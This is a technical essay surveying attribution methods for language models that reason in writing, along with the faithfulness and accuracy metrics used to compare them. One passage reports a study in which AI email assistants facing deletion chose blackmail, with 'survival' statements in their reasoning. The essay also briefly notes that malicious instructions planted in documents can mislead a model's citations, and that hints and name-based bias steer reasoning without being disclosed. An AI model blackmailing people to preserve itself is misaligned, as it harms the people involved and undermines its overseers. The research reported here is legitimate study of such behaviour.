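# Efficient approximate attribution across multi-step reasoning in language models

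## Background: crediting a model's words to earlier words

Attribution, for a language model, means crediting part of the model's output to the earlier text that influenced it. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot that has just read forty web pages would like to know which page caused it. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) mentions a real case in which Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the search system had placed a joke comment from Reddit in the model's context. An attribution method looks for such a comment automatically by scoring each piece of earlier text.

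Attribution is harder when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Most of the text before the answer is then the model's own, sometimes thousands of words, and each of those words also depends on earlier ones.

### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that each step is an ordinary classification problem, with an input that grows by one token each time. Any attribution method that works for classifiers therefore also works for a single generated token.

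A language model treats the user's words and its own earlier words alike, as preceding text. The difference matters for attribution, and *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the text into three parts. The prompt is what the model was given, including any documents. The reasoning is the working the model writes first, and the answer comes last. Suppose the prompt is "Anna buys 3 boxes of 12 pens. Her brother is 9. How many pens does she have?" The model writes "3 times 12 is 36" as its reasoning, then answers "36". When it produces that answer, the preceding text includes both the prompt and the reasoning.

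Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position (its embedding), and a stack of layers then updates it. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each position's vector on its own. Both blocks add their output to the vector, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

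Attention deserves one formula. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side. For position $i$, a head assigns a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ to every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and the weights sum to one. The head's output is

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a transformed copy of the vector at position $j$. So the contribution of each earlier token is a separate term in a sum, and $v_j$ is the same whichever later position is reading it. Several of the shortcuts in this field rest on those two facts.

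Attribution methods usually measure the model's output as a log-probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and products of that kind get absurdly small: a thousand tokens at 0.9 each give about $10^{-46}$. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a response $y_1, \dots, y_L$ to a prompt $x$,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

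Writing a 5,000-token response takes 5,000 sequential steps. Scoring an existing response takes a single run of the model, called a forward pass, because the tokens are already known and the model can process them all at once. A backward pass runs the calculation in reverse, from one output number to the inputs, and takes somewhat more compute than a forward pass.

### Scores, sources and targets

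The target span is the model-written text to be explained. A source is an earlier piece of text, such as a token, sentence or document, that might have influenced the target span, and an attribution score represents how much it did. A base method produces these scores in one step. Walker and Ewetz define it as a method that takes the model, a token $x_t$ and everything before it, and returns one score for each of the $t-1$ earlier tokens.

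*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses the usual definition of influence, in which a source influences a piece of text if removing the source would substantially change the model's probability of writing that text. Some base methods measure this change directly. Others save computation by using a proxy, which may not agree with the direct measurement.

Two related problems have similar names. Attribution to training data means finding which training examples shaped the model's weights, whereas here the weights are fixed and every source is in the text. The other problem is having a model cite its own sources. These citations are also generated text, so the model can cite a passage that supports the answer but had no part in producing it. Wang and colleagues found that malicious instructions in a document can also make the model cite the wrong passage.

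### The families of base method

Leave-one-out, the most literal approach, deletes one source, keeps the model's response unchanged, and scores that response again. The drop in log-probability is the source's score. This is a case of fixed-response scoring, and it takes one forward pass per source plus one for the intact text. Leave-one-out can miss redundant sources, as Wang and colleagues show with a question about the release date of a television season. If two passages each lead the model to the same date, deleting either one leaves the other to support the answer, so both can score near zero. Shapley values, from game theory, address this by averaging a passage's effect over many subsets of the other passages, but they take far more forward passes to compute.

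Some methods need less computation than leave-one-out. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes random subsets of sentences, records the log-odds of the original response each time, and fits a linear model that predicts these log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the linear model is its score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, which is reasonable because a given statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. TracLLM instead searches for the $K$ most important passages. It splits the context into $2K$ groups, scores each group, discards the lower-scoring half, splits the remaining groups and repeats. With 200 passages and $K = 5$, this takes six rounds of at most ten groups, so it needs at most 60 group scores, while leave-one-out needs 200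 scores.

Two other methods remove tokens in different ways. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) replaces a random 30% of the tokens with plausible substitutes from RoBERTa, a smaller model that fills in blanks, so that the text has no gaps. If the target token becomes less probable, the replaced tokens gain score and the rest lose some. This repeats until the model still ranks the target among its top three predictions when the lowest-scoring 70% of the tokens are replaced. ReAGent needs only forward passes, but it must run a new loop for every target token. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, proposed a method that starts with only the words just before the target and extends the context leftward. A token's score is the change in the model's prediction when the context grows to include it. This takes about $N$ runs for a document of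 $N$ tokens and covers all targets at once. A high score means that a token adds something that the text between it and the target does not already supply, so the earlier of two mentions of a fact may get almost no score.

**Gradients.** A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly, and one backward pass gives it for every input. The trouble is that a function can be flat at the very point where someone measures it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for a change it caused entirely. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (for text, embeddings of all zeros) to the real input $x$:

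$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + a(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, da.$$

The scores then sum exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over 20 to 300 points, each of which needs its own gradient calculation. Scores that satisfy completeness can still be noisy. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found that integrated gradients did not fix the noise that gradients show in large transformers.

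Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backward from the output, but it replaces derivatives with rules for dividing credit. The output starts with some amount of relevance, and each layer passes what it receives to the layer below, so the total stays the same. The hard part is choosing the rules. Some early versions for transformers applied them only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). AttnLRP supplies rules for difficult operations, such as the softmax that makes attention weights sum to one, and takes about as much computation as a single backward pass per target. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Revisiting LRP* that existing versions still ignore positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents word order, and that this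 breaks the conservation of relevance.

**Decomposing attention and vectors.** Attention weights can serve as attribution scores without extra computation, but averaging them over heads works well for some models and badly for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry get better results by learning how much weight to give each head, using deletions on a set of training examples. Decomposition methods also take into account the information each head carries. ALTI (2022) and its successor, Information Flow Routes (Ferrando and Voita, 2024), split the vector at a position into the terms that add up to it: one from each earlier position through each head, one from the residual stream, and one from the feed-forward block. Each term is scored by how close it is to the total. Information Flow Routes then works down through the layers from the output, keeping the connections that score above a threshold.

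All of this uses numbers that the model has already computed in one forward pass. On a standard test task with 50 examples, Information Flow Routes took 5 seconds, while a method based on repeated interventions took 8 minutes. However, Information Flow Routes treats the attention weights as constants, so it credits a token for the information that moved but explains little about why the model attended there. In the pens example, "How many pens" may matter mainly because it directs attention to the right numbers, and the method can easily miss that kind of influence.

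Most of these tools date from before 2025, and current work builds on them or competes with them. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and compares five of the earlier tools on 400 problems in which a model follows a chain of variable assignments scattered through filler text. The comparison measured how much of the relevant text appeared among each tool's highest-scored tokens. The share was about 79% for both Information Flow Routes and AttnLRP, and 30 to 32% for leave-one-out, ReAGent and context length probing. I would not conclude from this that removal methods are worse in general.

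The target here was only the answer. Deleting prompt text leaves the written reasoning in place, so the model can often still get the answer from that reasoning. For example, deleting "12" from the pens problem leaves "36" in the reasoning.

### Why length matters

Suppose a prompt has $N = 2{,}000$ tokens and the response has $M = 5{,}000$, most of them reasoning. The computation needed to score every token separately depends on whether a method works forward from the earlier tokens or backward from the later ones.

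| Method | Work required |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each prompt token | 2,000 forward passes |
| Leave-one-out, each prompt and response token | about 7,000 forward passes |
| Plain gradients, each response token as target | 5,000 backward passes |
| AttnLRP, each response token as target | about 5,000 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients, each response token as target | 100,000 to 1,500,000 gradient calculations |
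| Information Flow Routes, each response token as target | 1 forward pass, then 5,000 separate traces |

A forward pass with one token removed re-scores all 5,000 response tokens at once, so the number of passes needed for removal grows with the number of sources. A backward pass starts from a single number and returns a score for every earlier token, so the number of passes needed for gradients grows with the number of targets. A single backward pass from the summed log-probabilities of the whole response gives the prompt's credit for the response as a whole, but it doesn't show which response token depended on which source. A full record of those dependencies has 10 million entries linking prompt tokens to response tokens and about 12.5 million linking response tokens to earlier response tokens.

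The measured running times are long, as expected from the counts. Pan and colleagues report that integrated gradients can take over 10 hours to explain a 5,000-token response. Information Flow Routes, the fastest existing method they timed, took over 38 minutes for a target span of that length on a machine with five data-centre GPUs, or a little under half a second per token.

Pan and colleagues sped up the removal methods by running them on sentences instead of tokens, giving every token in a sentence the same score. This typically cut the running time by a factor of 20 to 50, which would reduce the 2,000 forward passes in the example above to between 40 and 100. Methods that start from the target don't get faster this way, since they already score all the sources at once. Speeding them up requires a way to handle many target tokens at once.

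## Direct influence and influence through intermediate steps

A model receives the prompt "Anna has 3 boxes of 4 pens and finds 5 more. How many pens does she have?" It writes "3 times 4 is 12. 12 + 5 = 17" and then answers "17". The "5" in the prompt affects the answer, and its influence can take three routes. Most attribution methods measure only some of them.

### Three routes from the prompt to the answer

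The "5" in the prompt can influence the answer most directly through attention from the position where the model predicts the answer. That position probably attends little to the "5" in this problem, because the model can more easily copy the finished "17" just before the answer. Attribution based on this attention therefore assigns most of the credit to the reasoning.

Information also travels through the hidden vectors at the reasoning positions. While the model processed its own "12 + 5 = 17", those positions attended to the prompt, so the vector at "17" contains more than the token's identity. It might also encode that the number counts pens or already includes the 5 extra ones. When the answer position attends to that vector, some of the credit belongs to "5" and "pens" in the prompt.

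The prompt also influences the answer through the written reasoning. The model wrote "+ 5" because the prompt contained a 5. If the prompt had contained a 6 instead, the reasoning would presumably have ended with "12 + 6 = 18" and the answer would have been 18. Attribution through this route credits "3", "4" and "5", and most people have this route in mind when they ask why the model answered 17.

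Fixed-response scoring can detect the first two kinds of influence, because the answer position can't attend to a deleted "5" and the model recomputes every hidden vector without it. But it blocks influence through the written text, because the reasoning stays in place. As in the earlier pens problem, the probability of "17" therefore hardly changes, and "5" gets almost no credit.

Scoring the reasoning along with the answer helps somewhat. The model assigns "+ 5" a much lower probability when no 5 appears in the prompt, so the prompt word gets credit for its effect on the reasoning. But that score doesn't show whether the answer relied on that part of the reasoning.

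### Three levels of causal question

These routes are easy to confuse with a separate distinction, about what kind of causal question someone is asking. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe three levels. For the sentence "12 + 5 = 17", they come out like this:

- **Internal mechanism:** how do the model's internal representations of this sentence affect its representations of later text?
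- **Distributions over possible reasoning:** if the model had written something else here and carried on freely, how often would it still have answered 17?
- **One given trace:** with the rest of the text as it stands, how much does this sentence raise the probability of the answer "17"?

The last two questions can have nearly opposite answers. The sentence matters a great deal in the text as written because it states the answer. But it may hardly matter if the model can continue freely, since the model would probably do the same sum in other words.

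Wei and colleagues analyze the given trace, an approach they call local causality. They chose it because users want an explanation of the specific reasoning they see, and because it requires only forward passes. Almost every method in the background section is local in this sense, including Information Flow Routes and AttnLRP, which use the model's internal numbers but still explain a single trace.

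### Resampling the reasoning

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, took on the question about distributions by running the model again many times. They chose 10 hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solves 25 to 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For every sentence in a trace, the procedure is:

1. Cut the text just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer, 100 times.
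2. Cut the text just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the first batch, drop the runs in which the replacement sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two batches.

The comparison uses KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. Write $S_i$ for the original sentence, $T_i$ for its replacement, $A$ for the final answer with $S_i$ kept, and $A'$ for the final answer without it. Then

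$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big],$$

where $T_i \not\approx S_i$ means that a separate sentence-comparison model rates the two as less similar than the median pair. Without this filter, a sentence could look unimportant only because the model kept rewriting it.

Sentences that make a plan or express doubt had more influence on the final answer than calculations and recalled facts. An older technique, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, ranks calculations highest. The two results are consistent if calculations mostly follow from earlier decisions. In that case, the model needs the calculation to answer, but it will do the calculation anyway once it has a plan.

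One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading digit needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence it proposes converting the number to decimal first, and from there its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, jumps. The jump doesn't appear if the model is forced to answer right after that sentence, because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

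Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The runs that keep one sentence also serve as the runs that replace the next, so each sentence needs only 100 continuations, or about 14,400 per trace. If each continuation covers half the trace on average, the model generates roughly 30 million tokens to explain one trace. Deleting each sentence in turn with the response fixed would take 144 forward passes over about 0.6 million tokens in all, without generating any new text.

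Even 100 runs can be too few. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate gets noisy when few replacements, say fewer than ten, differ in meaning from the original. Calculations like "12 + 5 = 17" are among the sentences that the model most often replaces with an equivalent, so the method is least reliable for them.

### Blocking attention between sentences

Resampling measures the total effect of one sentence on another, including effects that pass through the sentences in between. To find more specific links, Bogdan and colleagues also tried a method that needs less compute. They keep the text as it is, block all attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and measure how far the model's predictions shift at each later token. They then score each pair of sentences by averaging the logarithm of that shift over the tokens of the later sentence.

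In the base-16 problem, this linked the sentence where the model decides to check its answer, 20, both to a much later sentence that reports 19 and to the eventual explanation about leading zeros.

The stated aim is to isolate direct effects, but the block also applies to the sentences in between, so their hidden vectors lose the information too. The score therefore includes influence that travels through those vectors. It excludes only influence through changes in the text.

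Scores from the two methods correlate positively in 19 of the 20 traces, though the average correlation is only 0.20. It rises to 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart, where there is less room for indirect effects. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things and resampling is noisy. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training, which may distort the results.

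Bogdan and colleagues found a signal that takes even less compute to obtain, in attention heads they call receiver heads. These heads focus on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Reading them takes no extra forward pass, and the attention a sentence gets from them correlates at 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. The heads also seem to matter for accuracy. Switching off 512 of them cut the model's accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off the same number of other heads cut it to 37%.

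### The case against relying on one trace

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single trace is not enough to support claims about what causes a model's answer. One reason they give is that models repair their own reasoning. If an experimenter removes an idea, the model often reintroduces it a few sentences later, so the removal seems to have had no effect. They therefore keep resampling until they get runs in which the idea never returns, and measure the effect only in those runs.

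Macar and colleagues applied this to a test scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. They used 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Ordinary resampling gave fairly similar importance to every type of sentence. With the stricter measure, sentences that form a plan stood out, while statements about self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival") had almost no effect on the decision. The models also dropped those statements after one to four rounds of resampling. They don't take this as proof that self-preservation plays no part, since their measures don't examine the models' internal representations.

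Another problem is that artificial edits may understate influence. When the experimenters inserted handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Fixed-response scoring might understate influence for the same reason, because it also gives the model incoherent text, such as a sum that uses a number missing from the question. However, the experiment tested insertions into reasoning, and deletions from a prompt may have different effects.

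The experiment most relevant to attribution isolates influence through the written text. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They picked 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first few sentences of the trace, and let the model continue 100 times.

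The more of the trace they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The model could no longer attend to the hint and had computed all its hidden vectors without it, so only the wording of the reasoning could carry the effect. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. One sign of the bias was that the token "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning, so the model was apparently reconsidering less.

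A second study in the same paper suggests that this isn't limited to hints. A model decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical apart from the name. Across eight résumés, the kinds of sentences in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a white man. This is weaker evidence than the hint experiment because the figure comes from a regression and the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

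Explaining a single trace is still useful. Finding out whether the answer would have changed without a certain document requires running the model again. But someone who wants to know which page the reasoning behind a bad answer drew on can learn that from the existing trace, without generating 30 million tokens. The explanation has to connect the answer to the prompt through the written reasoning, and recursive attribution attempts to do this without new runs.

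### The argument for recursion

Walker and Ewetz object that existing methods keep only the direct influence of the prompt and discard the influence of generated tokens on one another. Pan and colleagues argue along the same lines. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. The answer depends on the reasoning.
2. The reasoning depends on the prompt.
3. Single-pass attribution gives credit to the reasoning and takes it no further back.
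4. Therefore single-pass attribution understates the influence of the prompt.

Answers vary in how much they depend on the reasoning. In the experiments above, some depended on it strongly, but Bogdan and colleagues chose problems on which the model was unsure, where reasoning is most likely to make a difference. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that larger models rely less on their stated reasoning than smaller ones, and that written reasoning may reflect the model's actual process better on harder tasks. A strong model could probably work out Anna's 17 pens from the prompt alone. If it did, attention from the answer to the prompt would carry most of the influence, leaving less to trace through the reasoning.

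There is firmer evidence that the reasoning depends on the prompt. Wei and colleagues compared the average influence of a prompt unit (such as a sentence) with the average for all earlier units, at each point in the reasoning of four models. The prompt's relative influence was highest at the start, then fell, and rose again somewhere between the middle and 80% of the way through. They suggest that the model first restates the problem, then works on its own, then returns to the prompt to check its result, but they haven't yet tested this explanation. If it's right, even late reasoning often depends directly on the prompt.

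The claim that single-pass attribution stops at the reasoning is too strong as it stands. When the target span is the answer, this is what different methods can pick up:

| Method | Attention from the answer | Hidden vectors | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights at the answer position | Yes | No | No |
| Leave-one-out with a fixed response | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradients, AttnLRP, Information Flow Routes | Yes | Yes | No |
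| Recursive attribution | Yes | Depends on the base method | Estimated |
| Running the model again on a changed prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AttnLRP and Information Flow Routes work backward through the layers, so credit that reaches the vector at the written "17" can continue to the "5" in the prompt. But any credit that reaches the embedding of "17" at the bottom layer stays there, because that embedding is the same whatever the prompt says. The prompt led the model to choose "17" at an earlier step, but that choice isn't part of the calculation these methods trace.

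Liang and colleagues' method assigns no credit to the reasoning tokens. It scores the same response twice, once with the full prompt and once with chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker, and divides the difference in score among the replaced tokens. The reasoning tokens are identical in both runs, so their embeddings contribute nothing to the difference. The method still misses influence that passes through the written text. If "12 + 5 = 17" keeps the answer almost equally probable in both runs, there is very little difference to divide among the prompt tokens.

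More accurately, the third step is that single-pass attribution stops at the *identity* of each reasoning token. Experiments are needed to determine how much credit is lost there.

### The evidence for absorption

In a pilot study, Pan and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model a problem that requires following a chain of variable assignments through a long text. The model answered once directly and once after reasoning, and was correct both times. As the reasoning got longer, the reasoning tokens' share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. The recovery rate, here the share of key prompt tokens whose scores ranked in the top 10% of the prompt, fell from 26% with a direct answer to below 10% with reasoning. Random scores would recover 10% on average, so with reasoning the scores were no better than chance at finding the evidence.

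Those figures deserve less weight than they may seem to because, according to the paper's appendix, the pilot used one example. The recovery figures also came from a perturbation method, essentially leave-one-out, according to the appendix, although the method given in the main text is AttnLRP. A drop is unsurprising for leave-one-out, which keeps the reasoning fixed, but for AttnLRP it would show that a method can follow hidden vectors through the reasoning and still miss the prompt's influence.

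Larger tests don't settle the question because their results differ widely. On variable-tracking problems in their main experiments, Pan and colleagues report recovery rates of 17 to 23% for AttnLRP and 14 to 25% for Information Flow Routes. Liang and colleagues report about 79% for both methods on the similar task described in the background section.

A high share of credit for the reasoning isn't necessarily a mistake. If a method spread credit evenly over a 2,000-token prompt and the reasoning that followed, the reasoning would get 71% of the credit at 5,000 tokens and 91% at 20,000. Longer reasoning could therefore explain part of the rise in the pilot.

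It matters more whether absorption changes the ranking of the prompt tokens. When Pan and colleagues evaluate single-pass methods, they discard the scores on the reasoning and rescale the prompt scores to sum to one. If every prompt token had lost the same proportion of its credit, rescaling would restore the right scores and recursion would be unnecessary.

The order can change, though, when some prompt tokens act mostly through the reasoning. Suppose a method explaining Anna's 17 pens gives 0.90 to the reasoning, 0.06 to the words "How many pens" and 0.04 to the three numbers in the prompt (the figures are invented). If we leave out the reasoning and rescale the rest, the question words get 60% and the numbers 40%. But if 80% of the reasoning's influence came from the numbers and 20% from the question words, dividing its 0.90 between them gives the numbers 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76 and the question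 words 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24, so the numbers now rank first.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. Pan and colleagues tested their method with and without recursion on multi-step questions. They deleted the highest-scored prompt tokens first and tracked how fast the response's probability fell. Their two measures, for which lower is better, were 0.127 and 0.209 without recursion, and 0.128 and 0.205 with one recursive hop. Recursion made the first measure slightly worse and improved the second by only 2%, though the paper describes this as a significant improvement.

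### Hops inside the layers

The steps discussed so far are ones the model writes down. A model can also take several steps without writing them down, as information moves up through its layers. If it answered "17" without any written reasoning, it would still have to combine 3, 4 and 5 somehow before the last layer.

*Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of such silent steps. It introduces MechanisticProbe, a tool meant to recover the steps of the solution from a model's attention weights alone. The tool uses a very simple nearest-neighbour classifier, so that success reflects information in the attention weights rather than the power of the classifier. It first predicts which statements in the prompt the solution needs, and then the step at which each one is used.

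In GPT-2, a small 12-layer model trained to find the $k$-th smallest of 16 numbers, the early layers attended to the $k$ smallest numbers, and the model picked out the right one only from about layer 10. The larger LLaMA 7B followed a similar order on simple logic problems and school science questions, finding the useful statements by the second layer and working out the next step in the middle layers. On the logic problems, useful statements were harder to detect among more irrelevant ones. The detection score fell from 45 with four statements to 9 with 24, on a scale where 0 is no better than an untrained model and 100 is perfect.

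Information can be present in attention weights without the model using it, so Hou and colleagues also removed attention heads from GPT-2. Removing the 10% that focused most on numbers of a particular rank greatly reduced its accuracy, whereas removing 40% of the heads that focused on particular positions had little effect. They ran this check only on the number task. Every task in the study had a one-token answer, so the model wrote no reasoning that could interact with its silent steps.

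A base method that works backward through the layers traces influence through reasoning steps that the model doesn't write down, but it returns only one score per source. It can attribute an output to "3" and "4" without showing that the model multiplied them. Recursive attribution adds hops only where the model wrote something down, so the number of hops doesn't measure how many reasoning steps the model took.

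The number of layers also limits how long a silent chain can be. Each layer moves information between positions once, so a silent chain in the 48-layer model that Bogdan and colleagues studied can pass between positions at most 48 times. Writing out an intermediate result removes that limit, because the new token enters at the bottom layer and the model can build on it. Writing out the result also creates the break that a single backward pass can't cross.

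## How attributions are tested for faithfulness and accuracy

An attribution method can be judged by its faithfulness or its accuracy. A faithful method's scores predict how removing text from the prompt changes the model's output. An accurate method gives its highest scores to the evidence that the task's designer planted in the prompt.

A faithful attribution can fail an accuracy test when the model doesn't use the evidence. Suppose a prompt asks where the author of *Hamlet* was born, and one of its ten passages gives the answer. A model that already knows the answer may ignore the passage, so masking it changes nothing. A faithful method then gives the passage almost no credit and fails the accuracy test, while a method that highlights any passage that looks relevant passes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives a similar example with photographs. An image classifier may recognize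 a car partly from the road beneath it, but a test that compares explanations with a box drawn around the car counts highlighting the road as a mistake.

### The test tasks

The comparisons in this field keep returning to a few tasks. Pan and colleagues had Qwen-3 8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, write responses to all of these:

| Task | What the prompt contains | What the model must do | Evidence used to measure accuracy |
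|---|---|---|---|
| Needle retrieval | Essays with inserted sentences like "The special magic number for X is Y" | Report the numbers for 2, 4 or 8 keys, or all 2, 4 or 8 numbers for one key | The inserted sentences |
| Variable tracking | Assignments (X1 = V, X2 = X1 and so on) scattered through filler | Follow a chain of 2 to 10 assignments | The assignments in the chain |
| HotpotQA | A question, the paragraphs that answer it, and distractor paragraphs | Combine facts from different paragraphs | The supporting paragraphs or sentences |
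| MoreHopQA | Passages and a question with an extra step | Combine facts, then calculate or manipulate the result | None |
| MATH | A competition mathematics problem | Solve it | None |

Needle retrieval, variable tracking and the long version of HotpotQA come from RULER, a long-context benchmark. RULER prompts can run to tens of thousands of tokens, but the main results here use 1,024-token prompts. To answer one MoreHopQA question, the model has to find the name of a film's director, Martha Coolidge, in the passages and then count the letters between the first and last letters of her first name ("arth").

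The magic numbers and variable values are made up, so the model can't know them in advance. HotpotQA's questions are about real people and places, which the model may already know about, so the *Hamlet* problem can occur.

Walker and Ewetz also use MoreHopQA and two datasets of their own, Facts and Math. In Facts, the prompt lists nine claims from Wikipedia and asks the model to repeat three of them. Math, which is unrelated to the much harder MATH benchmark, consists of 1,258 short word problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences.

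### RISE: deleting the highest-scored tokens first

RISE was originally the name of a method for explaining image classifiers. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced a deletion test to evaluate it, and papers on language models now use the name for the test. For a prompt and a stored response, it works like this:

1. Rank the prompt tokens by attribution score.
2. Mask the top 5% and measure how probable the model finds the same response.
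3. Mask the next 5%, and continue until the whole prompt is masked, after 20 steps.
4. Plot the response score against the share of the prompt masked, and take the area under the curve.

If the ranking is good, the curve drops early and the area is small, so lower is better.

Pan and colleagues define the test using the joint probability of the reasoning and answer, which for a long response is far too small to plot. The evaluation code they released solves this with logarithms, according to Liang and colleagues. It replaces masked tokens with an end-of-text marker and adds up the log-probabilities of all the response tokens. Write $F_k$ for this sum after step $k$. The code rescales it to

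$$s_k = \frac{F_k - F_{20}}{F_0 - F_{20}},$$

which is 1 for the intact prompt and 0 for the fully masked one. It clips values outside that range, and if the score rises after a step, it keeps the lowest value so far.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. The prompt has four tokens, "3 boxes 4 pens", and the response is "3 times 4 is 12". Its log-probability is −2 with the prompt intact and −12 with everything masked. Method A ranks the tokens "3", "4", "pens", "boxes", and method B ranks them "boxes", "pens", "3", "4". We mask one token at a time:

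| Tokens masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, method A | −2 | −7 | −11 | −11 | −12 |
| $s_k$, method A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Log-probability, method B | −2 | −3 | −4 | −8 | −12 |
| $s_k$, method B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Joining the points with straight lines and averaging the heights gives method A an area of 0.30 and method B an area of 0.65. Method A does better because it ranks the numbers first.

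The rescaling hides how much the prompt mattered. A log-probability that falls by 1 and one that falls by 500 both produce a curve from 1 to 0. If the model wrote its response mostly from memory, the test magnifies small fluctuations and counts them as much as a large drop. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, leaves out images if fully blurring them barely changes the classifier's confidence. Its threshold is only one in a million, though, and a language test would probably need a stricter one.

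### MAS: checking the size of the scores

RISE uses only the ranking of the tokens by attribution score. Method A would get the same RISE score of 0.30 whether its attribution scores were 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 and 0, or an almost uniform 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) showed this problem on image classifiers in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*. When they added a constant to every attribution score, RISE didn't change, while their own metric, magnitude aligned scoring (MAS), changed by 20 to 28%.

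MAS compares the response score at each step with $d_k$, the share of the total credit that belongs to tokens not yet masked. The difference between the two is a penalty, and the final score is the area under

$$s_k + |s_k - d_k|.$$

For method A's first set of scores, the remaining credit goes 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0. This matches the response everywhere except at the third step, where the penalty is 0.1, and the MAS score is 0.325. For the nearly uniform scores, the remaining credit goes 1, 0.72, 0.46, 0.22, 0, and the MAS score is 0.475. (The released code also clips and rescales the combined curve, which makes no difference in this example.)

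The formula printed by Pan and colleagues subtracts the share of credit already removed, while Liang and colleagues describe the share remaining. The remaining share is correct, because the original paper by Walker and colleagues defines the deletion curve as one minus the share removed. With the removed share, even a perfect attribution would get the maximum penalty at the last step, when all the credit is gone and the response score is zero.

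Pan and colleagues can't have computed their results with the printed formula. Under that formula, the sum at each step is at least the share removed. The highest-scored tokens go first, so the share removed averages at least one half, and no method could score below 0.5. But the paper reports MAS scores as low as 0.106. The formula is almost certainly a misprint that doesn't affect the results.

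When the remaining credit $d_k$ falls more slowly than the response score $s_k$, the MAS term $s_k + |s_k - d_k|$ equals $d_k$. For an attribution that spreads its credit widely, MAS may therefore measure little except how widely the credit is spread. For the nearly uniform scores above, the 0.475 is just the area under the remaining credit.

### Recovery rate and other measures of accuracy

The recovery rate is the share of known evidence tokens that a method places among its top-ranked prompt tokens, usually the top 10%. If $G$ is the set of evidence tokens and $T$ is the top tenth of the ranking, then

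$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

A perfect score may be impossible because the evidence can be longer than a tenth of the prompt. A tenth of a 1,024-token prompt is 102 tokens. The prompts in the hardest needle tasks contain eight planted sentences, which together exceed 102 tokens if they average 13 or more. At 20 tokens each, a plausible length since the model splits numbers into several tokens, they total 160 tokens, and the best possible recovery rate is 64%.

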